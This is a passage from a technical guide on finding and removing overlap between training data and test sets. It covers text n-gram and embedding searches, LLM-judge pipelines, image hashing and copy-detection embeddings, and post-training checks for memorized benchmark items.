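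Other remedies change what goes into the index. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* describes a search that removes templates that recur across a training dataset before comparing anything. *K2-Horizon* gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requires short items to match more closely than long ones.

The passage in a reading test can also dominate an item's overlap score. After early failures on two reading tests, SQuAD v2 and DROP, *Olmo 3* began scoring the question, answer and passage separately. It now matches mainly on questions and uses the answer or passage as supporting evidence when a question is short or edited.

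### Overlap ratios and longest common subsequences

Instead of asking whether any n-gram matches, a program can measure how much of the item does. *Optimsyn* (2026), on generating synthetic training data, uses 5-grams and calculates

overlap = (tokens of the test item inside a matching n-gram) ÷ (all tokens of the test item).

The filter measures how much of each test item is covered by 5-grams that also appear in a training example, and removes the example if the highest share exceeds 0.3. The 60-token question with four changed tokens, which a 13-gram search misses, scores 56/60, or 93%, because matching 5-grams cover every unchanged token. The 13-word instruction from the reading test would cover only 22% of a 60-token item, so the filter would keep an example that shared only that instruction. But an example that shared 20 tokens of boilerplate would score 33% and be removed.

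Developers define the overlap ratio differently, so their thresholds are hard to compare. NVIDIA divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in the question. If someone changes one token near the middle of a 60-token question, 35 of its 48 13-grams still match, an overlap of 73%. The *Optimsyn* formula with 5-grams would give 98% for the same edit. The denominator matters even more, because one quoted question may be 1% of a long web page but 100% of the test item. A developer that divides by the length of the page will miss it.

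A longest common subsequence is the longest list of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. It tolerates inserted and deleted words. Comparing a 60-token question with a 1,000-token document takes about 60,000 steps, so it makes sense to run the calculation only on pairs a faster method has already flagged. For *L20-Edu-135M* (2026), a small language model, the team rejected a training example only if it shared a 13-gram with a test item and the subsequence ratio was at least 0.60. The last such check removed 23 examples, 11 of them linked to the science test ARC-Challenge.

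Requiring both tests avoids flagging documents that share only a stock phrase. It also means that the subsequence test can't catch anything the 13-gram search has missed. The question with four changes would have a subsequence ratio of 93%, but the program would never calculate it. The team calls its check an engineering control, "not a proof of zero contamination".

### Embedding similarity

Finding text with the same meaning but different wording requires another kind of comparison. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The program computes vectors for the test items and the training data, then finds the closest pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and around 0 for unrelated ones. This can catch paraphrases and, with a multilingual model, some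 translations.

A single vector for a ten-page document barely reflects a question on page six. NVIDIA therefore cuts both texts into windows of 512 bytes, or roughly 85 English words, starting a new one every 256 bytes. It then uses the highest similarity between a window from one text and a window from the other. Embedding every window takes much more compute than hashing words, although using a small embedding model limits the amount.

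Embeddings also respond to topic and style, so they can produce many false matches, for example between two different logic puzzles. In three of the cybersecurity team's training sources, embedding similarity flagged 26.8%, 20.8% and 18.2% of the items in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After a language model checked the matches, the figures fell to 9.1%, 0.4% and 0.5%. N-gram matching had flagged at most 0.06%.

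Embeddings also don't replace string matching. In the source where *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* lists 83.1% of CTI-VSP as verbatim copies, embedding similarity flagged only 78.4% of the items, and the language model confirmed 72.6%. The more compute-intensive methods therefore missed at least some verbatim copies.

A threshold that works with one embedding model may not suit another. *Optimsyn* and NVIDIA both report results at a cosine similarity of 0.85, but they use different models. The distribution of similarity scores differs between models, so a developer that changes models has to set the threshold again.

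### A language model as judge

The method that takes the most compute is to show a language model a training sample and a test item and ask whether training on the sample would give an unfair advantage on the test item. This is practical only for a shortlist of pairs. We can infer from NVIDIA's counts and percentages that it searched about 23 million post-training samples for about 30,000 test questions, which makes nearly 700 billion possible pairs.

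NVIDIA's pipeline has four stages. It first reduces each sample to its problem statement (the user's turn in fine-tuning data, or the prompt in reinforcement-learning data). It then compares that text with every test question using embeddings and n-grams of 8 and 13 words. For each question, it shortlists the 20 samples with the highest combined score, plus the top two by each method alone. A pair of sample and question goes to the judge if its semantic similarity is at least 0.75 or its n-gram overlap is at least 0.5.

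The judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, labels the pair and rates the severity from 0 to 4. Four labels count as contamination: a direct copy, a paraphrase, a training problem whose solution yields the test answer, and a problem that needs the same method with different details. Two others, shared style and no relation, count as harmless. In the last stage, the program removes any sample with a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3. The severity rating helps with cases like the second fruit stall, where a problem may use the same method as a test item but still be ordinary practice.

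NVIDIA tested the pipeline on contaminated samples, which it made by altering the questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, in 13 ways. It mixed these with similar questions from other tests. On Terminal-Bench, n-gram overlap alone found 26.3% of the altered questions, embeddings found 61.2% and the judge found 87.5%. On GPQA, whose questions are shorter, the judge found 79.1%. It wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unrelated questions across both tests.

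| Alteration | Terminal-Bench 2.1, found | GPQA Diamond, found |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Only the middle kept | 82.6% | 63.1% |
| Made more abstract | 73.6% | 65.0% |
| Words deleted | 67.1% | 55.3% |

The table counts a question as found if any of the three methods caught it. Some of the misses are harmless, because the harshest alterations left text that no longer identified the original question. Real data are harder in another respect, since the judge sees only the shortlist, and NVIDIA acknowledges that the pipeline always keeps a contaminated sample that falls outside the shortlist. The limit of 24 samples per question could also matter if a question has leaked widely. If the same batch of data contains a hundred copies, one pass would leave most of them there. Repeating the search after each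 removal until nothing new turns up would fix that.

The pipeline also checks only problem statements, so it could miss leaked reference answers like those the Cursor snapshot may have contained.

### Rephrased and translated items

In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on reworded or translated questions from several public benchmarks. The model scored on a par with GPT-4, yet n-gram matching did not catch the reworded questions. This was a deliberate worst case, since an ordinary corpus is unlikely to contain a rewording of every question. But the team also found that 8–18% of HumanEval overlapped with widely used training corpora, using a detector that found candidates with embeddings and had GPT-4 judge them.

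NVIDIA found similar cases when it searched its own post-training data. Several problems from MATH-500, a public mathematics test, appeared in Chinese, and some of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. A puzzle about travelling a short distance reappeared with 50 metres in place of 500. Task descriptions from Terminal-Bench appeared almost word for word in reinforcement-learning prompts, after setup instructions and with different file paths.

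A developer that uses only n-grams will miss most such items, as *K2-Horizon* acknowledges. Anthropic's string-based filters also left rephrased questions from the mathematics competition AIME in the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, as a later section describes.

Test items in translated text are easiest to find in the source documents. Idahl and colleagues translated English documents into 36 languages and, as part of a training experiment, searched the English originals for test items. They left the flagged documents in the released corpus because they judged the risk to be low. A company that trains on the Finnish or Maltese part can find and search the English originals using the source identifiers included with each translation.

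If the originals aren't available, the test team can translate its items into the languages that matter most and search for the translations. Two translators rarely choose the same words, so the search works better with multilingual embeddings than with 13-grams. The judge can then compare the texts across languages. NVIDIA's pipeline detected translations almost entirely through the judge.

### Current pipelines compared

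Most large developers combine several of these methods, though few publish enough detail for an outsider to repeat the search.

| Model | How the developer searched | Test sets | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Five or more exact question-answer pairs; more than 40% overlap of 20-grams; canary strings | Not numbered | No count given |
| Nemotron 3.5 (October 2026) | 8- and 13-grams and embeddings, then a judge | 30 | 20,671 post-training samples |
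| K2-Horizon (November 2026) | Weighted 8-grams, with a cut-off score of 0.85 | 208 scanned, matches removed for 18 | 88,625 documents |

Anthropic used the 20-gram rule for longer test items, which rarely appear whole in one training document. The rule can still detect lightly edited copies. A 300-token item has 281 20-grams, and it would take at least nine changes to bring the overlap below 40%. This assumes that Anthropic divides by the length of the test item, which it does not specify. Staff then searched the training data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the tests, and found little contamination for many of the tests.

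*K2-Horizon* used a modified version of decon, replacing its default 5-grams with 8-grams so that a match needs a longer overlap. It found 197,149 matches in the 88,625 documents. The knowledge tests MMLU and MMLU-Pro accounted for about 85% of them, while GPQA Diamond had none. These totals exclude another 12,616 matches found in two datasets whose cleaning was unfinished.

The team scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results it reports. This keeps more training data, but scores may be inflated if someone later tests the models on one of the other benchmarks. A developer should remove matches to an in-house set even if it doesn't yet plan to publish the set, because it can't remove them after training.

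NVIDIA's 20,671 samples made up only about 0.09% of its post-training data, but they matched 1,808 test questions, or 6.0% of the total, including a quarter of MATH-500. The share of training data that matches is therefore a poor measure of the damage to a test. The 30 test sets include NV Chat Benchmark, a private set of 3,713 prompts that NVIDIA built to measure how well models chat. This is a rare published search for an in-house set, but NVIDIA does not say how many of the prompts matched. For the mid-training data, it describes a check against only the SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench coding tests.

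The check also involved sending questions to another company's model, so a developer that runs the same check on a private set needs the safeguards described earlier for outside judges.

A low removal count can come from clean data or from a search that misses a lot, so the counts do not show whose data were cleanest. The *FLUX* team also used decon and flagged only 243 of its 62 million documents, a rate hundreds of times lower than NVIDIA's. But it searched web-scale pretraining data for close copies from nine public tests, while NVIDIA searched question-and-answer data for paraphrases as well as close copies. NVIDIA therefore had more to find and better means of finding it.

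### Setting a threshold

No threshold suits every test, so the developer has to look at the matches. It can start with a threshold loose enough to return many false matches, sort the results by score, and divide them into bands. Someone then reads a random sample from each band and marks which matches would help a model answer the test item. The final threshold should go below the lowest band that contains such matches, as long as the developer can accept losing the falsely matched documents above it.

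Suppose 10,000 matches score between 0.5 and 0.85, and a reader checks 100 of them at random and finds three real copies. The best estimate is 300 copies among the 10,000, but with so small a sample the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 850. Even if the reader found none, there could still be up to about 300. In a case like this, removing all the matches, or having a language model judge all 10,000 pairs, may take less work than continuing to check them by hand.

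The *K2-Horizon* matches are easier to handle. About 172,000 of the 197,149 scored 0.95 or higher, and the team describes most of its matches as near-exact copies. It would be more useful to read the roughly 25,000 that scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and a sample from just below the cut-off.

Reading the matches reveals false alarms but not copies the search missed. To estimate how many it missed, the test team can plant altered versions of its own items in a sample of the training data, as NVIDIA did. If the search finds 90 of 100 paraphrases but only 40 of 100 translations, the developer knows to work on detecting translations. The team must remove the planted items before training. Long and short items may need separate thresholds, because the same score can indicate a full copy for one and only a shared instruction for the other.

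For a small private set, a loose threshold usually makes sense. Wrongly removing 1,000 documents from a corpus of 62 million loses 0.0016% of the data, while missing one real copy can spoil an item that took an expert several hours to write. False alarms matter more when data is scarce, as with a few thousand reinforcement-learning tasks, because each one removes something the developer paid for.

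### What to remove after a match

The developer can drop the whole document, cut out the matching passage, or drop the test item. Dropping the document is the simplest and safest choice. It also removes any answer, hint or discussion around the copied question. The *K2-Horizon* team does this. It usually removes little data, even when the search is broad. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing every row of a 630-million-row corpus that shared a 13-gram with any of 12 benchmarks, which took out about 820,000 rows, or 0.13%.

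Dropping every document that contains a match loses more text when the documents are long. OpenAI at first did this for GPT-3, but found that it was losing entire books over a single match. It switched to cutting out the matching text and the 200 characters around it, and still dropped any document that this broke into more than ten pieces. Cutting keeps useful text, but it can remove a question and leave its answer, for example when a textbook prints the question on page 40 and the solution on page 212. For a private set, cutting is worth the risk only when the document is long and valuable and someone has read what remains.

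Once the model has trained on the match, or when the match is in an inherited model's data, the developer can only drop the test item. Dropping items also does the most harm to a small set. If 6% of a 200-item set matched, as in NVIDIA's search, 188 items would remain. For a model that scores around 60%, the standard error would rise only from 3.5 to 3.6 percentage points. If a quarter matched, as with MATH-500, it would rise to 4.0 points, and the developer would lose 50 expert-written items.

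Removing matches may also change what the set tests. Items adapted from public sources are more likely to match than items written from scratch, so dropping them can make the set harder or easier and leave some skills almost untested. *Lexical Imprint* rescored its models without the matching test items and also trained new models without the matching training rows, which gives two ways to judge how much the overlap mattered (a later section discusses such comparisons).

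Removing a private test item requires stronger evidence of overlap than removing an ordinary training document. A developer can drop a training document on suspicion because losing one matters little. Before dropping a private test item, the developer should have someone with permission to see the test read the match, since a shared stock phrase doesn't justify discarding a good question. The log of removed text needs the same protection as the test files because, for a private set, it amounts to a partial copy of the test.

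## Finding overlap in images and image-question pairs

A vision-language test item includes a picture as well as a question, so searching the training data for its words checks only part of it. The same picture often appears with different words. For example, Wiedmann and colleagues list FineVision collections of color descriptions, long captions and text transcriptions that all use photographs from COCO, a public image collection. Someone may also have cropped the picture or saved it at lower quality, which changes almost every byte of the file but leaves the picture recognizable to a person.

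Matching words can also be weak evidence of overlap. *20/20 Vision Language Models* gives the example of "What is the title of this chart?", which appears with thousands of unrelated charts. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 20 public benchmarks with the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and found identical images, similar images, and similar questions about different images. As with text, most of the published evidence comes from public benchmarks.

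### Hashing images

The simplest check computes a hash of each image file, a short code that matches only if every byte is the same. It almost never gives a false match, but it misses copies that have been re-saved. In *Concentration, Not Uncertainty* (2026), on models that find camouflaged animals, a file hash found no copies of the CHAMELEON benchmark's images in the training data. Comparing the pixels of images with the same dimensions turned up 11 copies at the strictest tolerance and 41 at the loosest. After a further check for copies at other sizes, 16 test images still had no match, and the paper reports them as "unchecked" rather than clean.

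Hashing the decoded pixels instead of the file ignores differences in metadata or file format, but one changed pixel still changes the hash. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. A common version shrinks the image, converts it to gray and splits it into patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 broadest patterns and records one bit for each, depending on whether it is stronger or weaker than the median. Two images match if their hashes differ in at most a set number of bits, often 4 or 8.

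*AgroGround* (2026), on models for farm photographs, uses a 64-bit hash of this kind to catch copied, resized and re-encoded images. Cropping is harder to detect because it moves everything in the frame. The team also found that it had to compare every test image with every training image. Its early checks skipped some pairs, and it removed two more test images after a later audit of every pair.

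A 64-bit code also keeps almost no fine detail. If someone edited the price of plums on the fruit stall's board from €2.60 to €2.80, the hash would probably stay the same, even though Anna's change would fall from €2.30 to €1.90.

Different images can have similar perceptual hashes. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents*, compared their training data with 2,371 images from eight public test sets. They flagged 51 possible near-duplicates, whose hashes differed by at most 8 bits, but checked all 51 and found no real copies. If each of the roughly 17,000 training examples had one image, there would be about 40 million pairs to compare, and random 64-bit hashes would produce only about 0.01 matches. The false matches more likely came from images with the same broad layout, such as two white pages with a dark header.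 A stricter limit does not always prevent false matches. *ReVA* (2026) used a 4-bit limit to compare 558,128 training images with two public photograph collections, and the pairs it flagged were also false.

Medical scans are harder still, because two scans of the same body part look so alike. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) tried a 64-bit hash with a limit of 5 differing bits on a set of chest X-rays, and it flagged 93% of the test images as leaked. The team then measured the pixel correlation between each test image and its best match in the training data. The correlation was typically about 0.9 for both the chest X-rays and a set of brain scans, but only the brain scans had a second cluster close to 1. Raising the threshold from 0.98 to 0.995 reduced the number of flagged brain scans only from 460 to 432, which suggests that these were real duplicates. A developer can plot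 the same correlations for its own images. If there is no separate cluster near 1, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

A precise hash can also miss many duplicates. For *Dataset Collections* (2026), on three-dimensional medical images, reviewers checked 5,000 pairs by hand. About 99% of the pairs the hash flagged were duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the pairs it did not flag. Confirming each match with a more detailed hash can allow a looser first search. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), on training models to reason about images and video, accepts a 64-bit match only if the two images' 256-bit hashes differ by at most 10 bits.

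### Comparing images by embedding

A copy-detection embedding can find cropped or otherwise edited copies of an image whose perceptual hashes have changed too much to match. SSCD, a widely used network from 2022, turns each image into a vector. Its developers trained it to give altered copies of an image similar vectors and to spread the vectors of different images apart. The search program then compares the vectors by cosine similarity, as it does for text embeddings.

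Wiedmann and colleagues chose an SSCD threshold of 0.95 after trying several by hand. It caught photographs with mild crops and changes in brightness, but it wrongly flagged charts just above the threshold that shared a template but showed different numbers, and missed duplicate hand drawings just below it. *ViCLIP-OT* uses a threshold of 0.8 with the same kind of network. There is no standard value, partly because photographs and charts need different thresholds.

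General image embeddings respond more to what a picture shows than to whether it is a copy. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions, so two different photographs of a red bus on a bridge can have similar vectors. Meta trained DINOv2 on images without captions, but not specifically to recognize copies either. These networks are useful for making a shortlist, but using them to decide what counts as a copy is riskier, and different networks can disagree. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* used two image encoders to compare one test with a large collection of medical figures. One flagged 19 test images and the other flagged four, with only three images on both lists.

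Zhang and colleagues also had trouble finding one similarity threshold for all their datasets, so they adapted n-gram matching to images. They converted each image into a sequence of 32 tokens and looked for runs of eight tokens shared by a test image and a training image. A match means that roughly a quarter of the image overlaps.

| Method | Usually finds | Often misses | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
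| File hash | Identical files | Any image saved again | Almost none |
| Pixel hash | The same pixels in another file | Resized or recompressed copies | Almost none |
| Perceptual hash | Resized or recompressed copies | Crops and rotations | Two pages with the same layout |
| Copy-detection embedding | Crops and brightness changes | Some copies of drawings | Two charts from one template |
| General image embedding | Heavily edited copies | A test image inside a larger one | Two photographs of similar scenes |

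False matches also increase with the size of the training data. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), on tracing where images come from, gives the expected number for one image that has no copy in the collection:

expected false matches = *N* × *p*,

where *N* is the number of images searched and *p* is the average chance that two unrelated images match. FineVision has 17.3 million images. If *p* were one in ten million, each test image would have 1.7 false matches on average, and a private set of 1,000 images would produce about 1,700 pairs to check. Newer collections draw on many sources too. Farina, Udandarao and colleagues (2026), in *DataComp-VLM*, combined 160 datasets.

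A second program can check whether two shortlisted images line up. *MoLE* (2026), on visual reasoning, uses DINOv2 to find the 20 most similar test images for each view of a training image. It then finds distinctive points, such as corners, in both images and works out how one must be moved or stretched to fit the other. It discards the training sample only if the aligned pixels also agree. This should rule out the second photograph of a red bus as a match, but a geometric check doesn't always help. In the provenance study, DINOv2 alone found 61.2% of altered copies, compared with 60.9% when a geometric check was added under the same limit on false matches.

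### Requiring both the image and the text to match

*20/20 Vision Language Models*, from the data company DatologyAI, treats a training sample as leaked only if its image and its text both match a test item. The image similarity, measured with DINOv2, has to be at least 0.95. The text score has to be at least 0.8, where

text score = (n-grams of the test question and answer found in the training sample) ÷ (all n-grams of the test question and answer).

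The n-grams are four words long, or three if the test text has fewer than ten words. Joining the question to its answer creates n-grams that span both, which helps distinguish a specific test item from a stock question.

Suppose a bicycle retailer builds a private chart-reading test from its internal sales reports. One item shows a bar chart with the question "In which quarter did the shop sell more children's bikes than racing bikes?" and the answer "the third". Together, the question and answer have 15 words and therefore 12 four-word n-grams.

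| Image matches? | Text matches? | Training sample | Text score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The same chart, question and answer | 100% | Remove |
| Yes | No | The same chart, with "What color are the bars for racing bikes?" | 0% | Keep |
| No | Yes | Another shop's chart, with the same question and the answer "the first" | 92% | Keep |
| No | No | A map of cycle routes, with a question about distance | 0% | Keep |

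Only the first sample would let a model memorize the answer. In the second, the model sees the test chart but learns something else from it, and DatologyAI regards this as valid training data. The third gives the model practice in reading charts. The fourth is unrelated to the test item.

To apply the rule, the program first finds the highest similarity between any image in a training document and any test image. If this is below 0.95, it keeps the document. Otherwise, it compares the document's text with every test item and removes the document as soon as the text similarity to one item reaches 0.8. It checks every item because several questions may share one chart. Checking only the item with the most similar image would be faster, but the program might pick the wrong question.

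The second stage can therefore remove slightly more than the rule requires. The program would remove a document that matched the image of one test item and the question of another, even though neither item had leaked in full. DatologyAI accepts some false matches to avoid missing a real leak.

The retailer would also have to watch for captions that reveal answers. Suppose the training data contain the test chart above the sentence "In the third quarter the shop sold 140 children's bikes and 95 racing bikes." The caption reveals the answer but shares no four-word run with the test item, so the program would keep it. DatologyAI lowers the text threshold for tests whose facts appear in long passages of training text, but no threshold above zero would catch this caption. The program could also miss a reworded or translated question. If the image search left only a short list of candidates, the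 retailer could have a language model judge whether the training text reveals the answer.

Templates cause the opposite error, a false match. The retailer's software may draw a chart in the same style every quarter, and staff may ask the same question about each one. Last year's chart could then pass both thresholds, even though its numbers are different and training on it would only be practice. Comparing the numbers on the two charts, or in the spreadsheets behind them, would show whether the match is real.

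Some test items have almost no useful text, such as those in RefCOCO, where the model has to locate an object from a short description. For tests like this, DatologyAI uses the image alone and raises the threshold to at least 0.995.

DatologyAI acknowledges that its search can't remove anything the language model, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, memorized before the company began training. The same limit applies to the vision encoder, Google's SigLIP 2.

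### Removing on the image alone

Other teams act on an image match regardless of the text. MoLE discards a training sample once it has verified that the sample's image matches a test image. A matching question only increases the number of test images considered from 20 to 100. Wiedmann and colleagues also ignored the text when they compared FineVision with 66 public benchmarks, and then trained one version of their model without the flagged images.

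An image-only rule would catch the revealing caption under the bicycle chart, along with any paraphrase or translation of the question. It also works on data without questions, and the people who search the training data never need to see the questions or answers. Its main drawback is that it discards useful training data. If a test uses a COCO photograph, the rule may remove every caption and question written about that photograph.

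The better choice for an in-house set depends on where its pictures came from. If staff took the photographs and never published them, the training data should contain no copies. Any confirmed match then points to a leak, and the developer can remove it with almost no loss to the training data. The developer should also find out how the picture got there, since the question and answer may have leaked the same way. If the pictures came from a public collection, many matches will be legitimate, so the joint rule with a language-model judge makes more sense.

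A developer can treat different kinds of matches differently. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026), a paper on searching large images for small details, separates identical files, identical pixels and perceptual-hash matches. It calls the last group "near-duplicate candidates for sensitivity analysis, not proven contamination". The paper reports results with only the exact matches removed, and then with the near-duplicates removed too. If the two scores are almost the same, it matters less whether each near-duplicate is a real copy.

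### Vision encoders

Vision encoders often train on images alone or on images with captions, so there may be no question to compare. A developer that trains its own encoder therefore needs an image-only search. OpenAI ran one for CLIP in 2021, after training the model. It built a duplicate detector and checked 35 test datasets, finding a median overlap with the training images of 2.2%. To remove the duplicates before training, OpenAI would have had to know every test that anyone might later use.

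Before training DINOv2 in 2023, Meta used SSCD with a threshold of only 0.45 to find and discard images similar to those in its evaluation datasets, including the training portions of those datasets. This reduced a pool of 1.1 billion web images to 744 million. A threshold this low must have removed many images that were not copies, but Meta still had plenty left.

A developer should keep the vectors for its encoder's training images, so that when it writes a new private test, it needs to compute vectors only for the new images.

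### Scanned documents and video

A perceptual hash can miss two scans of the same page because they may differ in noise and angle, and it can wrongly match different pages that share a layout. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined a public test of classifying documents, such as letters and invoices, from tobacco litigation archives. They used CLIP to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page, then accepted a pair only if the two pages had at least 100 matching points and sufficiently similar recognized text. On 1,472 pairs they had judged by hand, this method made no false matches and found 82.9% of the true ones.

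One study of document classification found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training data. The share was 82% for specifications but only 4% for handwritten pages. The study also counted copies of the same form with different entries, which makes sense for this test because the layout largely gives away the type of document. If a private test instead asks for the total on an invoice, a training invoice that uses the same form with different entries would usually be acceptable training material, not a leaked test item.

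Validation pages overlapped with the training data at almost the same rate, 35.4%. Larson and Leach conclude that the duplicates came from the archive and that dividing the pages again at random would not remove them. A company that builds a test from its own scanned files could have the same problem and should group pages by form before dividing them between training and testing.

For video, M3OPD-Reasoner removes training clips that come from the same YouTube video as a test clip. It also compares perceptual hashes of the frames a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. These checks dropped 592 video examples from the reinforcement-learning data and none from the fine-tuning data. The frame check is quick, but it could miss a copy that someone had trimmed and uploaded again, because the frames at those three points would differ. Comparing frames at regular intervals across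 both videos would be more reliable but take more computing.

### How much overlap searches have found

Published overlap rates for images vary enormously, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | What it counts | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Test images similar to a training image | Up to 84.46% |
| Yang and colleagues | Test items whose answer follows from a similar image's caption | Up to 33.13% |
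| *ViCLIP-OT* | Test images near-duplicated in another dataset | 71.9% |
| Larson and Leach | Test pages duplicated in training, including shared forms | 35.2% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | Training images similar to a test image, in three older datasets | 2.15–3.05% |
| Wiedmann and colleagues | The same, in FineVision | 1.02% |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | Training documents that match on image and text | 0.19% |

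The first four rows give shares of a test, and the last three give shares of the training data. For FineVision, 1.02% is about 176,000 images.

The highest figures come from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping*. They compared three public benchmarks (SEEDBench, MMBench and MME) with three training sets, the largest of which had 100 million images. They counted a test image as contaminated if its CLIP similarity to any training image exceeded 0.9. The 33.13% figure comes from asking GPT-4, for each matching pair, whether the training image's caption was enough to answer the test question.

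The team chose 0.9 after pilot experiments in which higher scores indicated "high visual similarity". This does not show that two images are copies, because CLIP can also give high scores to different photographs of similar scenes. With 100 million training images, even a false-match rate of one in 100 million pairs would give each test image one false match on average. The caption result has the same weakness. A caption about a dog on a beach may contain the answer to "What animal is this?" for a photograph of a different dog, but a model that learned from the caption would still have to recognize the second dog.

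Yang and colleagues point out that real training sets are larger than the ones they searched, so actual contamination could be worse. A larger set could contain more real copies, but it would also produce more false matches. The 84.46% is therefore better evidence that the test images resemble common training images than that models had seen those exact images. Looking at a random sample of the matches, as Huang and colleagues looked at all 51 of theirs, would show how many are real copies.

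## Testing the trained model for overlap the search missed

A search of the training data can miss a paraphrase or a caption that gives away an answer, and it cannot cover data the developer never had, such as the data used to train an inherited model. After training, the developer can check the model for signs of overlap, for example by asking it to recite a test item or by changing the item slightly to see whether the score falls. The results rarely prove or rule out overlap, but they can show where to search again. Nearly all the published cases, as with the searches, involve public benchmarks.

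### Asking the model to recite test items

The simplest test is to give the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is good evidence of overlap if the text is long and hard to guess, but not if it is a stock phrase. Failure to recite the item is only weak evidence against overlap, because later training tends to suppress recitation and a model can learn an answer without memorizing the question's wording.

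OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the company became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks in this public coding test that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the software project concerned, had added a parameter with that name around version 4.1.

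OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each of the 500 tasks. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, tests and reference fix, and had 15 turns to draw out details it had not revealed. It could rewrite the instructions, change its questions or supply the opening words of the model's reply, depending on what had worked. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. In the strongest cases, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Staff also read the examples OpenAI published.

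| Model | What the prompt gave away | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Chat | The task ID and part of a sentence from the description | The class, the method and the new condition in the fix |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and the subject of the change | The file, the method, the four changed lines and a comment, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Wording from the description, and the fix with its line numbers |

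The GPT-5.2-Chat example is the weakest. Its prompt already suggested the main idea of skipping a database query when the username is missing, although the model added that the fix also covers a missing password. The Gemini example is more convincing because the prompt contained almost nothing. The model had seen the answer, but possibly on GitHub and not in a copy of the benchmark, because a task ID includes the number of the original change on GitHub.

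OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and asked other developers to do the same, partly because of contamination and partly because of flawed tasks. Engineers had reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. The two problems make each other worse, because a model that has seen the original fix knows details that a flawed test requires and the description omits. At the time, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI did not publish how many SWE-bench Verified tasks each model could recite, so the audit shows that the models had seen some answers but not how much this raised their scores.

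### Correct answers that do not follow from the working

A right answer after wrong working can also be a sign of recall. Anthropic describes a case in its system card for Claude Opus 4.5. The question, from the mathematics competition AIME, asks for the probability that a random subset of the divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. Contestants have to write this probability as a fraction in lowest terms and add the numerator and denominator.

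Claude counted 32,768 possible subsets, of which 27,904 had the right least common multiple. It then subtracted one for the empty set, which its count had already excluded, and arrived at 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671. Claude wrote out the sum and gave the result as 237, which is the correct answer to the question. (The correct fraction, 27,904/32,768, reduces to 109/128.)

Anthropic took this as a sign of memorization. When it investigated, it found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, all of which its text filters had missed. It does not say whether this question was among them.

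Another possible explanation is that the model corrected its mistake without writing down the steps. AIME answers are always whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that knows the format could tell that 60,671 was wrong. It might then have undone the mistaken subtraction and reduced the fraction. A mismatch between working and answer is a good reason to search the training data for an item, but only the search can show that the item was there.

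A developer can run this check on a whole private set by having a second model work out what the last step of each response implies and compare that with the stated answer. The check works best for mathematics and other tasks with a single definite result. It misses cases where the model recalls the answer and writes plausible working to fit.

### Telling recall from skill

A model may also match the reference answer because it solved the problem well. The Django fix that Gemini 3 Flash recited swaps one symbol for another in two patterns, and many competent Python programmers would make the same change, so the matching code is weak evidence that the model saw the fix in training. The matching line numbers are much stronger evidence, since nobody could work them out from the task ID.

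Anthropic addressed this objection in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which examines SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. On one problem, the model worked out, built and tested its own solution, then submitted a patch containing exactly the same helper functions as the reference solution.

To find such cases, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the reference and estimate the probability of memorization. Evidence included distinctive comments and copied code that could reasonably have been written another way. Anthropic told the model to discount overlap that a competent programmer would produce given the constraints of the problem. A separate rule flagged patches that copied a substantial amount of comment text.

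If any attempt by Mythos Preview or either of two earlier Claude models looked memorized, Anthropic dropped the problem for all three. It repeated this for every possible threshold on the auditor's estimate. At a threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each test. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, which ranged from 9.5 to 24.4 points on the full tests, shrank by at most 3.5 points. Anthropic concluded that memorization did not explain the improvement.

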